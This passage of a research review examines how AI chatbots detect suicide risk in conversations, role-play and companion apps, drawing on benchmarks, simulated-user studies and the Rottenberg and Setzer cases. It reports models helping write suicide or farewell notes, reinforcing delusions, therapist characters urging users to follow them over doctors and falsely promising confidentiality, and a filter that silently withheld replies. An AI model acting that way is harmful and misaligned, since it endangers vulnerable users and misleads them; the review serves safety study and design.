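More specific questions helped. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations using ten user profiles, three chatbots and three models playing the users. Three clinicians rated each conversation with a 30-item form, and the judge used the same items. Agreement, measured on a chance-corrected scale like kappa, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus.

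This is strong agreement about whether a chatbot behaved safely in a transcript, not a sensitivity of 81%, so a developer can't use it to estimate how many real users a system would miss. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. Belli and colleagues report that in early versions these users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Someone in Mara's position may instead type one line and change the subject.

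VERA-MH also evaluates only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or any handover outside the conversation, so a game like Reverie could stop correctly and get no credit for it. But developers can repeat the test cheaply. In May 2026, Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one provider's model at about $220, so a developer could run the test again after every important change to a character's instructions.

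### The newest scores

Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported in TIME on 9 October that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern that month. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. They also decided what a good reply to each should do, largely rewriting a model's draft. Three model judges then checked the replies of 25 models.

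The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the user's distress, and the best met 93.3%. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2%. On the full test, which also covers the help a reply offers, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. When models recognised the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3% of conversations, though in most of those they still directed the user to some human help.

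The recognition scores are only loosely comparable to sensitivity. Clinicians agreed on 75.1% of these judgements, because some wanted the reply to mention the danger explicitly and others accepted a reply that acted on it. The test also concentrates on people in distress, so a model that treated every user as suicidal could score well on recognition, and the scores give little idea of how often a model would interrupt an ordinary conversation.

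Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked it. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to the model's provider or to the service they used to access the model. It blocked 34.2% of attempts on conversations in the "escalation pattern" category, but only 0.8% in each of the categories for suicidal ideation and suicide planning. In effect, the filter was a stop condition, but it had the wrong trigger and did nothing except withhold the reply. The newer Fable 5.1 returned an empty reply in 1.7% of attempts.

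Models also scored lower when the user wrote several messages (68.5%) than when the user wrote one (74.2%). Nearly all the longer conversations had only three user messages, far fewer than in an evening with a companion app. Rein and colleagues couldn't establish why scores were lower, because the longer conversations may have been harder or had stricter criteria.

### Signs spread over many turns

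*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison that kept the user's words the same and changed how the models received them. The team wrote 12 conversations with five user messages each. In four, the user becomes openly suicidal. In another four, the danger appears through hints, remarks that sound like a farewell, or denials that don't fit the rest of the conversation. The last four are controls, in which the user is severely distressed but not suicidal.

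Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Doubao with Seed2.1 between 20 July and 5 August 2026. The models received each message in one of three formats. In the isolated format, each message went into a new chat on its own. In the reconstructed format, a new chat contained all the user's messages so far, with an instruction to consider everything. In the native format, the model replied after each message, as in a normal conversation.

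| Result | Isolated | Reconstructed | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised suicide risk, turns 3 to 5 | 65% | 85% | 71% |
| Asked directly about safety, turns 3 and 4 | 48% | 73% | 56% |
| Directed the user to suitable help by turn 3 | 4% | 46% | 4% |
| Directed the user to suitable help in time | 42% | 88% | 50% |
| Saw suicide risk in a control conversation | 12% | 22% | 18% |

The models directed users to suitable help in time in only 12 of 24 native conversations, compared with 21 of 24 reconstructed ones. They did worse in the native format even though, by the last turn, it contained every user message in the reconstructed prompt.

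The reconstructed prompt put the warning signs next to one another, removed the model's own replies and told the model to consider everything. Any of these changes could have helped, and the experiment can't show which did. The effect also varied widely between models. In native conversations, Doubao's success rate was 87.5 percentage points lower than with reconstructed histories, and Gemini's was 37.5 points lower. ChatGPT's was 12.5 points higher, a difference of one conversation in eight. With only eight risk scripts, the experiment is better evidence that the format can matter than of how much it matters for any one model.

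Suicidal intent is hard to detect partly because signs that are weak individually can be strong evidence together. Suppose a user mentions sleeping badly, then feeling like a burden, then having no plans for the summer, then wanting to apologise to an old friend. Suppose also that each remark is five times as common among people with suicidal intent as among everyone else, and that the signs are independent. From a starting probability of 0.15%, one such remark raises the probability of intent to about 0.75%, and all four raise it to about 48%. The true figure would be lower because such signs tend to occur together, but a detector that scores each message separately would rate all four remarks as harmless and miss the combined evidence.

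Even a chatbot that has the whole conversation may fail, because its earlier replies make similar replies more likely. If it treats the first remark as a sleep problem and gives bedtime advice for several turns, it will probably keep giving it. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation but don't separate it from others. The effect may be stronger in role-play, since the model also has a character and a plot to continue.

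Other tests suggest that subtle or gradually developing risk is now harder to detect than open danger. Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash and six general-purpose models all scored near 100% on a set of openly dangerous requests. The company Mpathic ran 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians, on six major models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported in May that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation.

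Good training labels for single turns are hard to get. When Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate the safety of individual chatbot replies, the clinicians' agreement was barely above chance (kappa of about 0.03). They had agreed much more (0.64) when they checked final replies against specific criteria. They were rating the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's risk, but their disagreement suggests that "mark the turn where it became dangerous" is a poor instruction for labellers.

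### What whole-conversation scoring adds and costs

A detector that scores the whole conversation can combine weak signs and detect when a denial contradicts what came before. It can also use earlier messages to interpret a user's private expressions. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who had explained a personal code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's classifier didn't flag the messages because they contained nothing explicit.

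The reconstructed format in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests a practical design in which a separate risk classifier receives only the user's messages, in order, and is told to judge them together. The role-play would continue in its normal format. This design would probably produce more false alarms, since the reconstructed format produced the most in the control conversations. Removing the character's lines could also make a rehearsed line look like a confession, so the classifier would need at least a short description of the scene.

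Scoring everything again after each message also takes more computing. Over thirty user messages, the detector processes 465 messages instead of 30. Keeping a running summary takes less computing, but the system may leave out a remark that seems unimportant at the time but matters later.

The loss of privacy is more serious. A detector that scores single messages can discard each one immediately, but one that scores whole conversations has to keep a record for as long as the scene lasts. For a companion app, that could mean months of intimate messages. Mara's record would also include her brother's debts, and he never agreed to any monitoring.

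Human review exposes private conversations to more people. If staff read every flagged conversation in the example with 100,000 users, they would read the conversations of 998 people who had shown no suicidal intent. In the random check on Ash, clinicians read 594 conversations with no suicidal or self-injury content to find six that had some. However, that check provided the only unbiased estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

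A developer can limit the damage by scoring the text during the session, deleting it afterwards and keeping only a brief note, such as "wish to be dead at turn 12, denied intent at turn 13". The note would help the system interpret a similar remark next week. But if a user complained about a stop, nobody could check the conversation to see whether the stop had been a false alarm.

Users need to know about any such monitoring, and some will write less openly once they do. Liu and colleagues note that people may delay disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear intervention or want to test whether they can trust the listener. A detector that scores very well on test conversations could therefore miss more people in practice if its users expect a stranger to read what they write.

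## How fiction and character roles hide danger

Even a detector that receives every message in order may be unable to distinguish a user's despair from a character's. Suppose a user and a model are writing a story about Tomas, a teacher who has lost his job, and the user gives Tomas the line "They'd all be better off without me." That sentence would be a warning sign in an ordinary conversation, but here the user may just be writing a believable character at his lowest point.

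### Craft, rehearsal or disclosure

The user may be a novelist who needs a convincing low point for his story. He may want to practice with an invented sister before telling his real one how bad last winter was. Or the line may describe how he feels tonight, and he may find it easier to say it through Tomas.

A role-play can be fiction or rehearsal and still reflect the user's own situation. Novelists draw on their own lives, and someone who rehearses telling a relative about suicidal thoughts is also telling the model about them. Ending that rehearsal would interrupt someone preparing to ask for help.

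A dark sentence is much weaker evidence of suicidal intent in a fictional scene than in ordinary conversation. Take OpenAI's figure of 0.15% as the starting chance that a user has suicidal intent, and suppose that in ordinary conversation people with intent write Tomas's line 200 times as often as everyone else. The line then raises the chance to about 23%. But almost any writer will produce a similar line in a story about a despairing man. If people with intent write it only twice as often there, the chance rises to 0.3%. The ratios are invented, and people who choose such stories may already be at higher risk, but the drop would be large under most plausible numbers.

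Better evidence comes from links between the story and the user's life. Tomas might share details that the user gave about themselves before the story began, such as their job, their sister and an argument last Sunday. The user might switch from "he" to "I", stop correcting the prose, or ask for a letter from Tomas that contains real people's names. A detector can use most of these signs only if it also receives what the user wrote outside the scene.

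The instruction to stay in character applies on every turn, while the stop rule may apply on only one turn in a hundred. The model may follow both instructions halfway, for instance by continuing the story and adding a crisis number below it.

### Help and harm in one reply

On 31 August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of how models respond to users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. The test included more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants released since May 2024. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

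Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than older models did. They also reinforced delusions and mania less often, in roughly 2% to 36% of simulated conversations depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test those older models only through the developer API, so they may have behaved differently in the apps where most people used them.

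Recent models were still willing to help with creative writing even when the details suggested that the story might be about the user's own suicide. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with such stories, farewell notes and similar requests when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce says that few cases of practical help with preparing for death remain, and that these tend to be tasks like writing farewell notes to loved ones.

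In these cases, models seem to treat the user's situation as a job to complete. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models often fail to detect the distress and "they'll still help with the task." An earlier Axios report on Mpathic's clinician-designed role-plays described a similar problem outside fiction, where models stayed agreeable when a user's goal, such as an extreme diet, was itself dangerous.

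Models increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. A model might urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway. This is an improvement on older systems, which more often gave the harmful material without expressing concern, but a safety test that only checks for a crisis number would still pass a reply that includes both the number and the note.

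Program code could also provide a simple safeguard by checking for replies that contain both a crisis number and the next part of a story. In such cases, the model has probably detected something worrying, so the code could hold back the story and send only a direct question about the user's safety. This would interrupt harmless stories if the model added a crisis number to every sad one, so the developer would have to fix that first.

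A resource banner can tell the user where to find help, but it doesn't stop the story. Transluce found that, apart from the banners, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer interface.

These results don't show how often dark stories hurt people. Transluce built many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. During the evaluation, it also identified creative writing about a user's possible suicide as a "gray area". Only half of the 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce has published its transcripts so outsiders can recheck the scoring, along with a template of its agreements with the companies.

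Schwettmann also described a friend who, during the research, shared suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, including Claude's prediction of how Schwettmann might react. The friend may have intended only a story, but including a real person's reaction connects it to life outside the fiction, which is a good reason for the model to stop writing and ask about it.

The model can decline part of a writing task and still help the user. 404 Media describes a test in which a user wanted a letter telling their family that the world was a simulation. GPT-5.2 declined to present this as literal truth and offered to help write a letter saying that the user's thoughts had felt intense and overwhelming. If a user asks for a farewell note, the model could similarly offer to help write a message that tells a sister how bad things are and asks her to come over.

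### When the model accepts the premise

Models can also recognise distress and still continue as if nothing had happened. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) compared conversations with distressed users who did or didn't also hold a delusional belief. They used 40 reported cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion to build 30 personas, each with one of three themes: a sentient AI, emotional dependence on an AI, or a spiritual mission. A language model played each persona twice, once with the delusion and once without it. Each conversation lasted 16 turns, moving from casual talk through mild and moderate distress to four turns involving self-harm, suicidal ideation or intent to harm others. Both versions began with the same casual turns.

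The full experiment produced 4,200 conversations with six models. Another model judged whether each reply confirmed the delusion, whether it enabled harm, and whether it directed the user towards support. Human annotators agreed with the judge fairly well on all three (alpha between 0.72 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In the delusional conversations, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and the three smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B, did so in 53% to 61%.

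In the last four turns, 66% of OLMo's distress-only conversations included at least one safety response, compared with 22% of its delusional ones. For Qwen, the figures were 37% and 11%. Counted by turn, OLMo's rates were 37.2% and 8.3%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B instead intervened more often when the user was delusional. Across all six models, delusional framing raised the odds of a safety response by 62% while distress was mild, but lowered them by roughly 37% once the user disclosed possible harm.

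The weaker models did detect the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues told them to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate in 88% to 99% of the last four delusional turns, close to the rate without a delusion. But "moderate distress" is a coarse label, and a model can assign it without detecting that somebody may be suicidal.

Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the problem builds as the model accepts one premise after another, which they call "narrative debt". Longer runs of accepted premises were correlated with fewer safety responses in delusional conversations (r = −0.44) but slightly more in distress-only ones (r = +0.26). Emotional validation didn't show this contrast. A third factor could explain these correlations. Stanford SPIRALS, which built a test from the transcripts of 18 real users, also found more delusional behaviour from GPT-5.4 when it received a longer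 stretch of conversation. The model's own accumulated replies didn't fully explain the increase.

This warning applies to role-play only by analogy, because *Lost in Delusion* didn't test fiction. A deluded user believes the premise, whereas a user writing about Tomas knows he is fictional. But in a role-play, the model is supposed to accept the premises. If accepting them makes it harder for a model to step out, models that improvise well will be harder to stop, and the risk will grow with the length of the scene.

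The team also tried adding a step before each reply in the four open-weight models. The table compares the odds of a safety response with and without this step.

| Extra step | Odds of a safety response |
|---|---|
| Assess delusional beliefs, then write guidance for the reply | 1.91 times |
| Assess distress | 1.88 times |
| Assess distress, then write guidance | 1.71 times |
| A fixed safety instruction | 1.71 times |
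| Write guidance without an assessment | 0.81 times (not significant) |
| Summarise the conversation | 0.61 times |

The last row suggests a problem for detectors that keep a running summary to save computing, because a summary that repeats the premise may reinforce it. Giving the detector the user's exact words avoids retelling the plot.

Assessing distress also made the models less likely to enable harm, but not when the user was delusional. Only the assessment of delusional beliefs with written guidance significantly reduced how often the models confirmed the delusion, and it depended on labels that were often wrong. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 62% of the distress-only turns as delusional, and OLMo missed 80% of the delusional ones. A developer who added the question "Is this fiction or the user's own situation?" to every turn should expect some errors of both kinds.

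### Therapist characters on Character.AI

A role can also make a model seem more qualified than it is. Many user-created characters on Character.AI present themselves as therapists, although the platform's rules forbid characters that give medical advice. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) held an open-ended conversation with each of five of the most-used generic "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. Their test user talked about mental health concerns and wanted to stop taking an antidepressant.

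At first the characters discouraged harmful steps such as stopping medication abruptly. Two of them eventually supported a gradual reduction under their own supervision and produced a personalised schedule. One of these also encouraged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. Five conversations by two consumer organisations can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a character may abandon an early warning later in the scene. A stop rule should therefore apply on every turn, regardless of the character's earlier good answers.

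All five characters also claimed that the conversation was confidential. Character.AI's terms allow it to share user data with third parties, and Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports a $10 million bid for both the app and the records of users' conversations. Real therapists explain the limits of confidentiality because they may have to tell someone about a serious risk. If a character has promised total secrecy, a later handover looks like a betrayal.

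Character.AI's design also makes stopping harder. Its chats have no timestamps, so users can't easily see how long a scene has lasted, and it sends emails inviting them to continue. Character.AI has since added some protections. At the very least, a platform shouldn't email users to come back to a scene that was closed because of suicidal ideation.

### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend found a long record of conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop. Rottenberg had given the chatbot a therapist persona named Harry. According to WKBW, she used a prompt instructing it not to refer her to mental health professionals or outside resources, and to keep everything private.

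Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, so the public account rests on the log and on what her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has written and said about it. Reiley shared nearly 1,800 pages with NPR. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Rottenberg told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, but her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. RNZ headlined its interview with Reiley *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*, and Transluce later tested this kind of writing task.

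Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, but it's impossible to tell from the log whether Rottenberg would have told anyone if Harry hadn't been available.

Fiction hid little in this case because Rottenberg was writing about herself and only the model was playing a part. Her statements about suicide could have triggered a stop rule, and a request for help with a suicide note would have been a stronger trigger. The prompt's instruction not to mention professionals was an earlier and much weaker signal. It shouldn't end a conversation, since many people already have a therapist and are tired of hearing about hotlines, but it could reasonably lower the threshold for asking a direct question.

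The developer should also prevent the character description from changing the stop condition. A user can make Harry warm, blunt or fond of football, but this shouldn't affect what happens when the user describes suicidal intent. A separate risk classifier makes this easier.

A better trigger might still have achieved little if the action had been to recommend 988, because ChatGPT already did that. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person with intent to die needs to be connected to a human trained in assessing suicide risk. Of the scheme's four parts, the action was the weak one because it did not include a handover to a person.

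A user-made therapist isn't a danger sign in itself. WBUR (2025) reports that Abhigna Yerabati was lonely and irritable when she created a ChatGPT therapist called Bhumi. She talked with it for hundreds of hours over more than seven months and says this was what she needed to start healing. A rule that stopped all role-play with invented therapists would have stopped her conversations with Bhumi as well as those with Harry.

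### Sewell Setzer and the last exchange

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, formed an intense emotional bond with a character on Character.AI before he died by suicide. The character's role obscured the meaning of what he said in their last exchange. He told the character that he would come home as soon as possible, according to IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Is Not A Therapist'*.

In a love story, a line about being "home" together is ordinary. It contains no words that a phrase list would include, and a classifier that scored it alone would be unlikely to flag it. The line becomes alarming if earlier messages mention wanting to die, or if "home" has come to mean a place where the user and the character can be together only after death.

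Setzer's mother sued Character.AI and Google, and a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, rejecting the companies' free-speech argument. That ruling didn't decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Aquilina and colleagues cite one of her court filings and note that no court has ruled on its allegations. The reported exchange is evidence of what Setzer wrote to the character, but a few lines of conversation can't prove or disprove the allegation that the product's design helped to cause his death.

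A stop rule could have used facts besides the words, such as the user's age. If the system had any indication that he was 14, it could have set a lower threshold for leaving a romantic scene and checked on him outside the role well before the last exchange. The check would have had to come from the system in plain language, because if the character had asked whether he was all right, he could have answered as part of the love story.

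### Room for dark stories

Banning despair from fiction would be bad for many users. People write about suicide because they are novelists, because they lost somebody and want to imagine that person's last year, or because they survived an attempt and want to describe it from the kind of distance that drama therapy depends on. Some of these writers may also be at risk, and *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws from at-risk users may discourage them from seeking further help.

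The subject of a story should therefore not be a trigger on its own. If Tomas's job and sister start to match the user's, the model can step out of the story once and ask whether any of this is about the user. This interrupts a novelist for only a minute. If the user asks for a note that a real relative could receive, or says "I" where the story had "he", the model should step out more readily and pause the story until the user has answered.

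If the system asks the question in every chapter, a novelist who has answered it six times will type "no" without reading it, and so will someone whose true answer has changed. The system could record that the user has confirmed the story is fiction, and ask again only when something new connects Tomas to the user.

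## Detecting emotional escalation and stagnation

A novelist who truthfully answers that Tomas is only a character can still become more upset with every page. No single message shows escalation or stagnation, so a system has to compare what the user writes now with what came before.

### Tracking distress from turn to turn

The most direct method is to ask users to rate their distress. *Why do patients go off track?* (Schilling, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) studied 413 outpatients who filled in a short checklist of depression and anxiety symptoms before every therapy session. A role-play moves much faster than a course of therapy, and a checklist on every turn would ruin it. A developer could instead put a slider from 0 to 10 beside the chat and ask the user to move it whenever their distress changes. But a slider that stays at 4 may mean that the user feels the same, or that they are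 now too upset to move it.

A system can also score the text, but the distress check that Aquilina and colleagues added before each reply would cause problems in a role-play. Its lowest rating, "none", includes distress that is hypothetical or belongs to someone else, so a model could give that rating to anything the user says in character. Its highest rating is "moderate", so it can't detect when a user's distress rises from moderate to severe.

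A longer scale doesn't automatically solve this. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) uses five levels of negative emotion, from neutral or curious at the bottom to disgusted or grief-stricken at the top. The scale is meant to make a simulated user get worse on cue, and its order is doubtful as a measure of danger. Fear is at level 4 and disgust at level 5, but a user who is disgusted with a colleague may be in much less danger than one who is frightened.

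*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) scores the chatbot's replies instead of the user's messages. Its method, GAUGE, compares the probabilities the model gives to emotional words as it writes with a pattern learned from harmful dialogues. One score measures how closely a reply matches the harmful pattern, and another how strongly the emotional words feature in it. GAUGE adds only 2–3% to the running time, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many developers don't have.

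GAUGE's accuracy was modest. Given one harmful and one safe dialogue, it would score the harmful one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard and 50% for guessing. Park and colleagues warn that a sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" could score as risky. Although they describe one of GAUGE's scores as the direction of the conversation, it comes from a single reply. To detect escalation, a developer would still have to store the scores and compare them across turns.

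Whatever the source of the ratings, a system can compare each one with the user's own baseline:

change from baseline = (current rating − usual rating) / usual variation

Suppose one user's ratings average 3 and another's average 6.5, and both typically vary by 1.5 points. A rating of 7 is 4 points above the first user's average, or 2.7 times the usual variation, but only 0.5 points above the second's, or 0.3 times the usual variation. Comparing users with their own baselines also helps with less obvious signals. In Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, a clinical psychologist pointed out that very short answers may indicate withdrawal in one client but be normal for another.

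However, a new user has no baseline, and 9 looks normal for someone who is at 9 every night. The system therefore also needs a fixed level that counts as high for everyone.

### Three rules applied to the same ten turns

In an invented example, Daniel is rehearsing a break-up while a model plays his girlfriend. The system records his distress from 0 to 10 on every turn and applies three rules:

- The level rule fires when distress reaches 8.
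- The slope rule fires when distress is at least 3 points higher than it was three turns earlier.
- The swing rule fires when the last three changes, ignoring their direction, average at least 3 points.

| Turn | What happens | Distress | Rise over three turns | Average swing | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daniel says hello | 3 | | | |
| 2 | They make small talk | 3 | | | |
| 3 | He says they need to talk | 4 | | | |
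| 4 | She asks what is wrong | 5 | 2 | 0.7 | |
| 5 | He says he wants to break up | 6 | 3 | 1.0 | Slope |
| 6 | She starts to cry | 6 | 2 | 0.7 | |
| 7 | He makes a joke | 3 | −2 | 1.3 | |
| 8 | She asks whether he ever loved her | 7 | 1 | 2.3 | |
| 9 | He changes the subject | 4 | −2 | 3.3 | Swing |
| 10 | He writes that he ruins everyone he loves | 8 | 5 | 3.7 | All three |

The slope rule fires five turns before the level rule, but at the moment Daniel came to practise. If it closed the scene, he would never get past his opening line. It could reasonably trigger a brief check instead, where the model steps out of the role to ask whether he wants to carry on.

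The swing rule depends on how the system interprets the joke. Daniel may have felt better for a moment, or he may have been avoiding the feeling. In Lee and colleagues' study, an expert read a client's laughter and smiley emojis about a fight with her sister as avoidance, because they didn't fit what she was describing. If the system scored the text of Daniel's joke at face value, it would record relief. By turn 10, the level rule should clearly fire, and his words would justify leaving the role even if the score were lower.

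Rating errors affect the slope rule more than the level rule, because a slope combines the errors of two ratings. Suppose Daniel's true distress stays at 5 and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The level rule then has about a 1% chance of firing by mistake at least once in ten turns, while the chance for the slope rule could be as high as 12%. Averaging neighbouring ratings would reduce these false alarms but delay correct alarms.

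*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) argues that developers mostly train models on single replies, so models miss gradual shifts and then either repeat themselves or start moralising too early. This is a reason not to rely on the model that plays the girlfriend to detect escalation or stagnation. A few lines of code that compare stored ratings can catch gradual shifts, though they can't correct a bad rating.

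### Depression scores after four Character.AI characters

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) measured distress before and after role-play with four Character.AI characters: the Joker; Sukuna, a sadist; Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive; and a man possessed by a demon. Each had more than 5 million recorded interactions. The team tested them in two conversational styles: Meow, which favours quick wit, and Roar, which adds strategic reasoning.

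GPT-4o played the users, with histories and habits of thought based on patient profiles that clinical psychologists had curated. Three simulated patients with depression each had eight ten-round conversations with every character in each style, for 96 conversations per style. Before and after each conversation, the simulated patient filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

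Depression scores rose in 34.4% of conversations in the Meow style and 44.8% of those in the Roar style. These figures include rises of a single point, but clinicians treat a rise of 5 points as meaningful. Ten Roar conversations (10.4%) reached that threshold, seven of them with the character Alex Volkov. Scores rose in all of Volkov's Roar conversations but only a third of his Meow conversations, so a developer who tests a character in one style can't assume the result holds in another.

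The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, including sleep and appetite, and a ten-message conversation can't change how someone slept or ate before it. The simulated patient also had the conversation in its input when it answered the second time. A higher score therefore shows that GPT-4o gave more depressed answers after a harsh conversation, not that anyone became depressed. Without a comparison conversation on a harmless topic, it's hard to know how many of the one-point rises were ordinary variation.

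The conversations weren't typical either, because another model steered them towards sensitive topics to look for weaknesses. Making simulated patients more lifelike wouldn't fully solve the problem. Mental-health professionals rated the simulated patients in *SimAI* (2026) as realistic, but the paper cautions that those ratings don't establish that the simulations share real patients' psychological mechanisms.

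### EmoGuard's advice to the character

Qiu and colleagues also built a safeguard, EmoGuard, that changes the character's behaviour without stopping the scene. After every three turns, one component checks the user's messages for distress and frustration, another checks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests how the character could respond. A fourth combines their output into short advice for the model playing the character. In the team's example, Alex Volkov stays in character but drops the dismissive language.

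EmoGuard isn't a complete stop condition because it has no threshold for leaving the role and no handover. It also reviews the conversation only every three turns, so in Daniel's rehearsal it would respond to the turn-5 rise one turn late and wouldn't review the remark at turn 10 until turn 12. It could run alongside a level rule that checks every turn.

With EmoGuard, the share of conversations with a rise of at least 5 points fell from 9.4% to 0% for Alex Volkov under Roar, and from 4.2% to 0% for the demon under Meow. However, the paper also gives a higher baseline for each condition. It reports 29.2% for Alex Volkov, which the team gave as its reason for choosing him under Roar, and 8.3% for the demon.

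The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the 9.4% comes from a second run, the rate fell by about 20 percentage points without any safeguard, which is twice the improvement that Qiu and colleagues attribute to EmoGuard. The zeros are encouraging, but they come from the same kind of simulated patients that the team used to refine the system.

### Conversations in which the chatbot gets worse

Escalation can also show in the chatbot's replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, which simulates users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. Each simulated user also has one of six goals, such as getting agreement with a harmful belief or permission to do something risky. The team tested all 30 combinations three times on each of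 nine chatbots from 2024 and 2025, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

A model judge scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Its ratings of single turns correlated moderately with those of 27 clinicians (r = 0.49), slightly better than the clinicians' ratings correlated with one another (r = 0.41). Concern generally rose as conversations went on, fastest with simulated mania and psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues identified four patterns:

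- Low risk: concern hardly rises.
- Gradual escalation: concern builds over several turns.
- Early escalation: concern rises after the first turn and stays high.
- Recovery: concern rises and then falls.

A slope rule suits gradual escalation but could miss a conversation that goes bad almost immediately and stays bad, because the slope soon flattens. A level rule would catch that conversation. Some conversations can recover, which is a reason not to end every one at the first bad reply. Developers can't tell from these conversations how common each pattern is in ordinary use, because the model playing the user was instructed to provoke failures.

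The team then tested early intervention. They took the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 and continued the conversation from both the original reply and a calmer version. The calmer version led to a less concerning next reply, and the difference remained detectable over five later turns without significant fading. The effect was modest, with a coefficient of −0.41 on the ten-point scale. Some of it could come from the judge, which had the earlier conversation as context and might have scored later replies more harshly when that context included the original reply.

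Even so, this is useful evidence for acting early, although the action was much milder than a stop. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest a classifier that checks each reply and triggers a rewrite before the user reads it. It could respond to a reply that encourages hopelessness even if the user shows no sign of distress. But SIM-VAIL scores the chatbot, not the user's distress, so a calmer reply doesn't establish that the user is calmer.

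### Scenarios based on 18 real cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts from 18 reported cases of severe harm involving chatbots, covering addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The team varied the user's age, gender, income and circumstances to turn these cases into 2,160 scenarios. In each scenario, the user's messages move through clinical stages from early signs to a crisis.

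Four models replied to every scenario. GPT-5-mini classified 37% of the replies as making matters worse, 53% as improving them and 10% as doing neither. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5 improved matters in 76% of its replies at the first stage of a crisis and 93% at the fourth. For Euryale, which people use for companionship and role-play, the figure was about 26% at both stages. A developer who chooses such a model for its lively characters would need a much stronger external safeguard.

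Across the models, early signs were harder to handle than most later ones, which fits the idea that a slope rule could help before anything looks like an emergency. But the judge, GPT-5-mini, had a description of how each scenario was expected to end. In one early message, a child calls the chatbot her secret best friend, and a friendly reply looks worse to a judge with that description than to someone meeting the child for the first time.

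The team also wrote the simulated users' messages in advance, so the users never reacted to the replies. A user who received excellent help at stage 1 still deteriorated as scripted. The 37% therefore reflects a judgement of the replies' quality and doesn't measure how many conversations made somebody worse.

### Signs of stagnation

Repetition and rising distress can occur together. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a simulated patient who compared depression to a flooded mine. The model playing the therapist kept debating swimming and tunnel shafts, and the patient became more detached, eventually claiming to have no body or self. The paper calls this co-rumination, meaning excessive, repetitive talk about problems and negative feelings without looking for solutions, and identifies it as the main driver of the most severe deterioration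 in its simulations. The slope rule might catch such a conversation, but it wouldn't catch one that repeats itself while the user's distress stays at 5.

Stagnation has several signs that a system could measure, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How a system could measure it | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same theme keeps returning | Similarity between the embeddings of recent messages | The user is working through one difficult subject |
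| The user keeps asking for reassurance | A count of questions with the same meaning | The earlier answers were vague |
| No new thought or action appears | Turns since the user last added one to a running list | The user needs time, or mainly wants company |
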